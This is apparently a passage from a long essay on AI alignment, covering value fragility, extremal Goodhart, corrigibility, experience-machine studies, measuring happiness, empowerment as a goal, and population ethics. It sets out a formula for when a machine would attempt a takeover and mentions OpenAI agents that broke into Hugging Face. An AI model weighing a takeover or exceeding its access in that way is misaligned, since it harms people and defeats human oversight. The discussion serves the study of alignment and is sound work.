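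Another reader suspected that an image designed to excite the human brain's face-recognition circuits as much as possible would also look grotesque. If so, people's own concepts would fail the test Soares set for machines, and we manage with them because nobody searches so hard for their flaws.

### From fragility to a takeover

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that the closest thing he could find to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart. Once a machine searches beyond the range where its values and people's agree, the outcome it ranks highest may be worth no more to people than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth next to nothing. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

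He defines value fragility as a relation between any two agents. If their values differ even slightly after each has thought them through, a future that one agent optimizes very intensely will be worth little to the other. Whether reflection makes agents' values converge is a separate question. Two people might start with different opinions and reach identical values after reflection, in which case fragility would not be a problem between them.

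The word "intensely" matters most when the machine's values are similar to ours. The usual example of a misaligned machine is one that wants only to make paperclips, and even a weak attempt at that produces very little that people care about. However, a machine that tries to be honest and helpful, but has a slightly odd idea of helpfulness, may behave like a truly helpful one until it considers very unfamiliar options. Carlsmith worries that the paperclip example also brings in undefended assumptions, namely that the machine always wants more, cares about the distant future as much as the present, and has only one goal.

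Fragility says that people would dislike what a machine did with the world. Whether the machine would try to take over the world is another matter, and Carlsmith breaks its incentives into five factors. In a simple version, the machine attempts a takeover if

pT + (1 − p)F − C > S,

where p is its chance of success, T is how much it values a successful takeover, F is how much it values a failed one, C is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and S is how much it values the best future in which it leaves people in charge.

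Suppose T is 1 and F and C are zero. The machine then attempts a takeover if p is greater than S. If a future run by people gives it 99 per cent of what it could want, S is 0.99, and it needs a better than 99 per cent chance of success. If fragility makes that future nearly worthless to the machine, so that S is 0.05, a 6 per cent chance is enough. If the machine dislikes deceiving people enough to raise C to 0.1, it never attempts a takeover when S is 0.99.

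Fragility makes the biggest difference when a takeover is difficult. If a takeover were certain to succeed and had no downside for the machine, even one that was 99 per cent content would take over to gain the last 1 per cent. A machine with perfect human values might do the same, because it could expect to run the world better than people do. Fragility would then affect only whether people liked the result.

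*IABIED Book Review* quotes the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. For this to be true, human values must be fragile, and the machine must also have lasting goals about the world, pursue them despite any scruples it has learned, and be able to win against humanity. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the book leaves open whether the machine could win, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

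### The same argument between people

The extremal Goodhart argument is not specific to machines, and *An even deeper atheism* applies it to people, whose values also differ at least slightly. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost nearly everything of value. If these friends still held their views after careful thought, they would be much like paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

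Moral theories show how this could happen. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and later branch off to different towns. Almost every theory approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, but the theories diverge when taken to extremes. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while one who only wants to end suffering might prefer an empty universe. Those who want pleasure could also disagree about which kind is best. Reading a book or falling in love may even change a person's values slightly, and by this logic they should not trust their later self with the universe.

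Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He believes a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that made paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him and still thinks machines must match human values exactly has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people. The usual answer is that people's values would converge if they knew more and reflected for longer. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People have similar genes, brains and upbringings, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for their values to converge. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* raises a related doubt about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. It is hard to be sure that such reflection ever settles, or that it has only one possible outcome.

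Grace used the same differences to argue for tolerance. If people still disagree after reflection, then human values occupy a region, and a machine whose values fall inside that region is no worse, on average, than having some other person in charge. Even one person might end up in different parts of the region depending on how their reflection went. She allowed that the outcome could still be a great loss to someone who much preferred their own part of the region and had expected a share of the future.

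This leaves defenders of extreme fragility with a dilemma. If slight differences in values ruin everything, most futures that people might choose are ruined too, and a perfectly aligned machine would save only the people whose values it had. But if people can tolerate one another's futures, a machine doesn't need to match anyone's values exactly.

I think most defenders would say the best reply is that people differ from one another in milder ways than machines would differ from us. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people share an enormous "reef of values" that they never notice. Two people who disagree about comfort and novelty usually both want some of each, and as the two-goods calculation showed, getting the weights wrong does far less harm than leaving a good out. This explains most everyday disagreements reasonably well, but it doesn't cover the person who would prefer an empty universe.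 It also makes the outcome depend on what kind of mistake a machine makes, which was Grace's point about faces.

Some people think that most human futures would go badly too. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* records an exchange in which MacAskill says he expects people to ruin the future even if alignment goes well. He still disagrees with the book about how likely extinction is and what to do about it, so someone can expect human futures to go badly without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusions about machines.

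### Modest demands and a little kindness

A machine might be easy to satisfy. If it gets 99 per cent of what it wants from a few computers, and would need whole galaxies for the rest, people can spare the computers. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider deliberately satisfying such wants. For example, a machine that has come to care about high scores would be very easy to please, because a developer can award them. The proposal applies only while nobody has caught the machine behaving dangerously, and only if the rewards don't make it less useful or more ambitious.

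Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that a machine with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can satisfy completely, and that a single such preference is enough to make it want more matter and energy. The arithmetic supports them if there are many preferences. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being insatiable, a machine with 100 preferences has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one insatiable preference, and a machine with 500 has a more than 99 per cent chance.

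Carlsmith makes two objections to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). First, the book's authors haven't shown that a machine would have so many separate preferences, since training might leave it caring only about something like reward. Second, a machine that wants a little more still has to weigh that gain against the risk of failure and its dislike of what it would have to do. The second objection seems stronger, but it loses its force if the machine is almost certain to win.

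People might also survive if the machine cared about them slightly. Carlsmith observes that an agent that gives some weight to how things go by another's standards will also promote the other's values as it optimizes. The weight could be very small. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a billionth of them would be at least 100 stars, which is plenty of room for humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this confuses caring a little about the right thing with caring a lot about something similar. A machine might care about "free people getting what they want" in many ways that would go badly. It could grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It could hold people to the moral opinions of the 2020s for thousands of years, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them because they are so numerous. Its other preferences might also interfere.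 People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and a machine that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to edit them.

The examples show that a small kindness may not be one people would recognize. They are weaker evidence of how often it would go wrong, because a list of bad interpretations doesn't show which one training would produce. Language models already interpret the phrase well enough to reject the nematode paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a machine could in principle aim at what people are trying to do, without anyone listing and weighing every human desire. They doubt that current methods could produce such a machine, and would in any case regard losing all but a billionth of the universe as a tragedy.

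### Many machines instead of one

The argument so far assumes that a single machine controls the future. Many people find fragility less worrying if power is divided among many machines with different values, but Carlsmith has had trouble finding a good reason for this. If one machine values paperclips, another staples and a third drawing pins, they might divide the universe and each fill its share with what it values. People's values would be no better represented than under a single machine, unless one of the machines happened to share them. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents could bargain so well that they would act like one agent and no longer compete.

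A reader of *An even deeper atheism* objected that this way of thinking would make ordinary population growth a disaster, because every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the reader thought hardly anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader doubted that adding many AIs of roughly human ability would be any worse, as long as they were not warlike and didn't band together against people.

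Treating other agents with different values as a pure loss overlooks the trade, inventions and company that a larger population brings. People can share in these benefits without everyone wanting the same universe, but only if they have something to offer or some power to defend themselves. Yudkowsky expects machines to become so much more capable that people would have neither, and could be left out of whatever bargain the machines reached. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view, and concludes that good values need some real power behind them, though not complete control.

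Institutions already rely on a version of this. Grace pointed out that many people with bad values behave acceptably because the law and their own interests give them reasons to, so society can tolerate values well outside the ordinary human range. She thought the tolerable range would probably be smaller for more capable creatures, which have more ways around the rules. Dividing power therefore gives the most protection while machines are still weak enough for people to hold a significant share of it.

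### Machines that accept correction

Exact values matter much less if people can keep changing the machine. Grace has argued that the danger then depends on whether people correct machines faster than machines gain influence. Some companies and politicians already have aims that differ from everybody else's, and laws and social pressure correct them imperfectly. She saw no obvious reason why the errors must outpace the corrections if a machine doesn't take over suddenly.

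Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that current training would give a machine a slightly wrong long-term goal, and that the future would be worthless if the machine maximized that goal hard enough. He puts most of his hope in avoiding machines that pursue long-term goals this way, and building ones that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, even if their reasons for refusing seem strange to us.

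The refusal has to concern the action itself. A machine that wants there to be as few lies as possible might lie today to prevent five lies tomorrow, whereas one that simply won't lie tells the truth today even if it foresees that this will lead it to lie later. Carlsmith wants machines to refuse to take over in this second way. An odd concept of honesty or obedience would then do little harm, provided it ruled out dangerous actions in the situations the machine met. He compares this to a program that recognizes cats, which may be reliable enough to use even though someone can fool it with a specially altered picture that would never fool a person.

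The comparison holds only if nobody searches for the altered picture. Carlsmith concedes that people will want some machines to pursue long-term results, such as profits, and these machines will have a reason to look for plans that their refusals don't quite cover. The burning building example has the same problem, except that here the clauses are inside the machine. He would therefore restrict what machines can do as well as their goals, and he asks for good behaviour only at a particular level of ability and in a particular setting.

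Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a machine's willingness to let people fix it matters more than a perfect list of values. But they think this willingness impairs the machine's ability to steer the world, and they expect it to be harder to maintain in more capable machines. A machine that pursues any goal well will usually achieve less of that goal if people change the machine. Neither side has tested this on a machine that could win a conflict with people over whether to change it.

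Evidence from weaker systems is mixed. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, noted that language models behave well in many situations they did not encounter in training. He argued that anyone who counts their failures as evidence should count these successes too. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face eight months later may not be such a case either. But his plan depends on machines refusing to do this kind of thing whatever their goal, and hundreds of those agents did not refuse.

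Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain machines smarter than people. If developers have to do it at all, he wants them to do it only briefly, with early machines that can help find a safer method.

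## Whether happiness is what people want

A machine that accepts correction and refuses to seize power still needs a goal that serves people. Even if it could recognize happiness in strange cases and pursued it faithfully, somebody would have to say what kind of happiness they meant. Hibbard first chose the feelings that show in a face, then long-term satisfaction with life, which he explained by pointing to research on a third target, human flourishing. Many economists would choose a fourth, giving people whatever they want.

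### Four things a machine could maximize

Hedonism is the view that a life is good only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. A machine that followed it would try to make every moment pleasant. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness* cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who takes the present to last about three seconds, which gives a seventy-year life roughly half a billion waking moments. Improving those moments by improving the events in a person's life would be slow. Wireheading, which means acting directly on the brain's reward circuits with electrodes or drugs, could make them all more pleasant without changing anything else in the person's life.

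Satisfaction with life is a judgement, and it can differ from how a person feels. A woman training for a marathon may feel terrible most mornings and still think her life is going well. Someone can also enjoy a long party and think he is wasting his life. A machine that maximizes satisfaction can improve people's lives, but it can also lower the standards people use to judge their lives, a failure Hibbard conceded in 2012.

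In reply to Powell's complaint about pleasure centres, Hibbard cited a review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. It distinguishes hedonic well-being, which is pleasure, from eudaimonic well-being, which is living fully as a human being. A related view in philosophy, the objective goods theory, holds that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. A machine designed to promote these goods would need a list of them and a weight for each. It might also force a man who is content counting blades of grass to serve his community instead. Adding autonomy to the list could prevent this, but the AI Safety Book questions whether a list on which autonomy and happiness can override everything else still contains many separate goods.

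The fourth target, fulfilled desires, differs from satisfaction because a wish can come true without anybody noticing. If a father wants his children to do well after his death, he may get what he wants and never know. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an overwhelming desire for another dose every morning. An addict with a free supply for life would have thousands more fulfilled desires, so a machine built to maximize the number of fulfilled desires would hand out the drug.

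Choices are also a poor guide to what people want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which children could point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would get the other. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats anyway. A machine that inferred preferences from these choices would conclude that the children preferred two treats. The brain also has separate processes for wanting and liking, so people can crave things they don't enjoy.

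### Nozick's machine and Yudkowsky's pill

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you desired. You would seem to write a great novel or make a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose your experiences in advance and then forget choosing them. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them, and they want to be a certain kind of person.

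The argument against hedonism is that people would hardly give up so much pleasure for reality unless reality was good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long considered this argument decisive. It isn't a strict proof, because people can value something that isn't good for them. But designing a machine to give people what they want requires knowing only what they value.

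Yudkowsky (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, after talking to the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real discovery could not match it. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible, but said he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness is therefore their only reason. Someone who takes a painkiller while writing may want both to relieve a headache and to finish the page. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that no other result of an action ever matters.

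Yudkowsky concedes part of the hedonist's case. He thinks a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room has no value if nobody sees them, and that a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and also enjoys it. He cares about freedom in the same way, and would mind if a hidden puppet master had arranged people's lives, even if they never found out. A machine powerful enough to make everyone happy could easily control their lives like this.

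### How hedonists reply

Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who defends hedonism, gave a sharper version of the objection in 2006. He compared two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, both full of love, courage and scientific discovery, except that one takes place in an experience machine. Hedonism implies that they are equally good for the people who live them, and most readers disagree. Crisp suspects that this reaction is left over from early human groups, which admired successful hunters and so came to treat achievement as valuable apart from the enjoyment it brings.

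In Sotala's theory of values, people come to value things for their own sake because those things brought rewards in the past. Even if this explains why people want real achievements, they still want them.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), suggest that morality distorts the comparison. The real scientist helps other people and the one in the machine doesn't, so readers may rate the real life higher for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the scientist. They also suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Adam Kolber had proposed testing for this in 1994 by asking people whether they would leave an experience machine if they learned that they had always lived in one.

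The reply that people refuse to plug in for moral reasons defends hedonism as a theory of what is good for a person, but it does little to justify a machine that maximizes pleasure. If people refuse because they want to be of use to others, a world of pleasure machines would take away something they want. The charge that their refusal reflects a bias is more serious, because people might stop caring about reality once they understood why they had preferred it.

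### Testing the intuition

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, a philosophy graduate student, published an experiment based on Kolber's idea. He asked students with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in an experience machine. When told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent wanted to return to it, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. When told that they were really in a maximum security prison, only 13 per cent wanted to leave the machine, and when told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

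The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13 per cent figure, which may reflect a dislike of prison more than indifference to reality. The Monaco result is better evidence of status quo bias, since a millionaire's life offered both reality and luxury. But each group had only about 24 students, and the design makes the machine the status quo, so it replaces a bias against the machine with a bias towards it. De Brigard still argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that such biases affect people's choices, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life where users find meaning.

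Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. When he gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year students, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as worrying that the machine might malfunction. In his own version, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Of the 77 students who read this version, about 55 per cent thought Boris should choose the machine for his own sake.

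Support for the machine rose by about 40 points between the two stories, but status quo bias explains only part of the rise. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 16 points to removing other distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the even split between the machine and reality.

Boris also had much more fun in the machine, so someone who valued reality could still have chosen the machine for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally enjoyable. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality for Boris. They could not answer "equally good", but Rowland also asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A subtler problem is that Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality in this version, so even someone 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose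 reality for him, on the small chance that it matters. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

Weijers's result is more useful for that, because about 45 per cent of his students chose reality for Boris even though the machine was vastly more enjoyable.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people might sensibly refuse to change worlds because they would lose their friends and family. Weijers tested this with American adults online, again telling them to consider only what was best for themselves. In the first version, 42 per cent of 140 people accepted a place in an experience machine. In the second, all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would never be in contact again, and 68 per cent of 101 people accepted. The 26-point increase suggests that some people will give up pleasure to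 be with real friends, but not to live in a real world without them. This counts against hedonism as much as a love of reality would, unless people were thinking of their duties despite the instructions.

People's answers depend a good deal on the wording. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that only 29 per cent of participants would plug into the experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill with a similar effect on their feelings. The pill tests something different because it leaves people in touch with the world around them, but it is also closer to what a machine might do to make people happy.

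In 2021, Kimberley Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about the whole future instead of a single life. They considered a world in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that produced constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that people should try to achieve. Disgust at the comparison with heroin may have lowered the figure, and participants may have judged the morality of the plan as well as the pleasure. Both are problems when testing a theory of well-being, but the moral objections are still relevant to whether an AI should carry out such a plan.

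### What people choose when happiness is only one consideration

In 2012 the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied more ordinary choices in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*. They gave about 2,700 people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. One job, for example, paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while another paid $140,000 but left time for only six.

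People chose the option they expected to make them happier about 83 per cent of the time. That is strong evidence that happiness matters, but random choices would have matched half the time, and an option that is good for happiness is often good for other things too. When people's choices differed from what they expected to make them happier, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped to explain the choice.

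An adviser who recommends whatever would make people happier will usually recommend something they would choose. A powerful maximizer of happiness could do much worse, by sacrificing people's purpose or control to make them slightly happier.

The choices in that study were hypothetical. In 2014 the same four economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted real rankings of the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students also ranked the hospitals by how happy and how satisfied they expected to be there. These rankings implied substantially different trade-offs from the real ones, for example in how much a hospital's prestige was worth. Rankings by expected life satisfaction were closer to the real ones than rankings by expected feelings of happiness, which somewhat supports Hibbard's change of target.

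Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot studied the trade-offs directly in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. About 4,600 Americans then chose between situations that offered a little more of some aspects and a little less of others. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people valued a small increase in each aspect. Happiness and life satisfaction ranked high, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values.

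Some of the 136 items on the list overlap, so this doesn't mean people have 136 separate values. People may also give more weight to being a good person in a survey than they do in life. But if happiness were all they wanted, they would have had no reason to trade it for any of the other items.

### Measuring happiness

Subjective well-being is how people rate their own feelings and their lives. Surveys often ask people to place their life on a ladder from 0, their worst possible life, to 10, their best. To measure feelings, researchers may contact people at random moments and ask about their mood, or have them reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. Britain's statistics office asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile their lives feel, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. A person can score high on one measure and low on another, so a machine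 would need a rule for combining them.

People also get used to changes in their lives. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 22 lottery winners, 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents how happy they were on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the neighbours 3.82 and the paralysed people 2.96. The paralysed group was clearly less happy, though many readers remember the study as showing that people adapt to anything. Later surveys that followed people for years found that serious disability often lowers satisfaction permanently.

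When ratings do recover, people may really feel as well as before, or they may have changed what they mean by "7 out of 10". In the first case the rating is accurate, but it doesn't show that people might still sacrifice a great deal to walk again. In the second case the rating is wrong. In either case, a machine that maximized long-run ratings could treat a lasting loss as harmless.

Comparisons between people have a similar problem, because one person's 7 may be another's 9. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang pointed out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that survey answers usually rank levels of happiness without measuring the gaps between them. Suppose everyone in one town is "fairly happy", while in another town half are "not happy" and half are "very happy". If "not happy", "fairly happy" and "very happy" count as 0, 1 and 2, the towns have the same average. If they count as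 0, 1 and 3, the second town is happier on average, and if they count as 0, 1.5 and 2, the first town is. All three scorings keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers which one to use.

Researchers can partly correct for this by having everyone rate the same thing, such as the life of an imaginary person, to find out who tends to give higher scores. The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for imaginary lives as for their own.

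A crude measure may still be good enough to detect disasters. The AI Safety Book describes how a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. A model trained on people's ratings of written scenarios scores that action at −6. Developers could let a machine pursue some other goal and penalize any action whose score falls below a threshold. This requires a much less accurate measure than maximizing the score would, although a machine that searched hard enough could still find harmful actions that the model rates too highly.

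### Whether a broader definition is enough

Jacob Cannell, who defended the idea of learned concepts in the 2022 exchange, thought happiness would probably work as a target if it included satisfaction, curiosity and self-actualization. This broader definition answers many of the objections above, because an experience machine doesn't satisfy real curiosity and a person with an electrode in the brain doesn't develop any abilities.

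A broad definition of happiness has to specify how much each part counts and when it is genuine. For example, it has to settle whether curiosity counts if the discovery is an illusion, and how much comfort a machine should take from someone to help them realize their potential. Arbital's *Happiness maximizer* sketches how people who start by proposing smiles as the goal move on to pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally "do what I mean". By the last step, "happiness" stands for most of what people care about. The broad definition is a better target because it restores the complexity that the simpler ones left out.

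Cannell can accept a broader definition of happiness, because he expects machines to learn the concept from data. But labeling that data is difficult. A person's face or voice gives some evidence of how they feel, but much less of whether they are developing their abilities or whether their friends are sincere. As the definition gets broader, Hibbard's recordings contain less of the information the machine needs.

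Hibbard had encountered this problem in 2006, when he explained to Powell how a machine would recognize long-term satisfaction. He wrote that people also express their emotions through what they say and "the whole way they live". A machine that studied all this would have far better evidence than faces provide, but it would also be learning about most of human life. Hibbard acknowledged that it might need motives besides a desire for people's happiness.

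### Keeping people's options open

Cannell would rather have a machine aim at people's empowerment, their ability to influence their own future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a formal measure that needs no description of what an agent wants. If s is the agent's present situation, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent's sensors detect n steps later, then

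E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions would tell us about the result.

If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A woman in a room with eight unlocked doors to different places has 3 bits. If somebody locks four of the doors, she has 2 bits, and if only one is left unlocked and she has to leave, she has 0. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If there are two doors and each leads to the other's destination one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

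*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) suggests that nearly everyone would like more health, wealth and power, at least as options. These help with most long-term goals, so a machine that provided them could help people without knowing what their goals were. It would also have a strong reason to keep people alive, since the dead have no options. This aim is appealing because it can be defined in one line and seems to avoid the complexity of human values.

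The measure counts results regardless of how much they matter. Someone who can paint a wall in any of 1,000 shades has almost 10 bits, while someone who can either stay in a violent marriage or leave it has 1. To rank the second choice higher, the machine would again need information about people's values, in this case about which differences they care about.

People also use up their options on purpose. A good dinner costs money that could have bought something else later, and marriage and children rule out many other lives. A machine whose only goal was to keep people's options open would discourage all of these. Cannell accepts part of this, which explains the "almost" in his title. He offers empowerment as a substitute for people's long-term goals and would have the machine learn their short-term pleasures separately, which he expects to be easier. But bringing up a child is a long-term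 goal, and the commitment is part of why many people want to do it.

Critics also object that a machine might make people hungrier for power so that they acquire more of it. Cannell thinks it would be easier for a machine much more capable than people just to give them resources. Critics also worry that the machine might remove every challenge or help people do something foolish, and Cannell largely accepts the second risk.

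Maximum influence may not be desirable. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarizes a proof by the AI researcher David Abel that no agent can maximize both its empowerment and its plasticity, roughly how much the world can influence the agent. People who want to learn, or to let a friend change their mind, want some plasticity too.

Early trials are modest but encouraging. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained assistants to give a user's actions more influence over what happened next, without working out what the user wanted. A year later, Evan Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant wrote the predictable parts of a program and stopped where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a test with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to a standard assistant,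 and participants accepted more of its suggestions. This shows that the assistant was pleasant to use on a task where the options that mattered were fairly clear. It doesn't test what would happen if a powerful system maximized this measure of influence.

In another experiment, reported in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues had assistants maximize one person's empowerment in small simulated worlds that two people shared. The assistants often reduced the other person's influence. A machine serving billions of people would need a rule for dividing power among them, just as it would for happiness.

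### Whose happiness, and how to add it up

Hibbard wanted his machine to value the happiness of all humans, but humans may not be the only ones who can be happy. The AI Safety Book considers digital minds, which might one day feel pleasure and pain. Some could be "super-beneficiaries", able to enjoy far more happiness than a person while using fewer resources. If the same resources could support either one happy person or a thousand equally happy digital minds, a machine that maximized total happiness would support the digital minds instead of the person. Counting only human happiness would prevent this, but it might ignore a great deal of suffering.

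Even after deciding who counts, the machine needs a way to combine people's scores. The model that rated the coin and the plug gives −4.6 to a story in which the narrator diverts a train so that it hits one person, and −7.9 to one in which the narrator lets it head for three. Most people would rank the stories the same way, but the second score is less than twice as bad as the first. The model had learned to rate how unpleasant a scenario sounds rather than add up the harm to everyone in it.

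Hibbard wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness. Suppose one plan gives two people happiness scores of 6 and −2, while another gives each 1.5. The first has the higher total, 4 to 3. If unhappiness counts double, the first plan's total falls to 2 and the machine chooses the second. Many people would approve, but they would disagree about whether unhappiness should count twice or ten times as much.

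When the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest total happiness also has the highest average, because the average is the total divided by that number. The two outcomes can differ if the machine's choices affect how many people exist.

| World | People | Happiness of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Large | 30 | 4 | 120 | 4 |

A machine that maximizes total happiness chooses the large world, and one that maximizes the average chooses the small one. The first machine would also choose 1,000 people with a happiness of 0.1 each over the small world, because their total is 100. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant, because enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones.

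Using the average avoids this but also gives strange results. If ten people live in misery at −5, adding ten more at −4 raises the average to −4.5, so the machine would count the extra misery as an improvement. It would also count adding an eleventh person with a happiness of 7 to the small world as a change for the worse, even though that person would be glad to be alive and would make nobody worse off.

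Hibbard's conditions averaged people's scores and gave everyone who died the lowest possible score. If the machine kept counting the dead, every birth would eventually add another lowest score to the average. The machine would therefore have a reason to prevent births unless it could prevent death.
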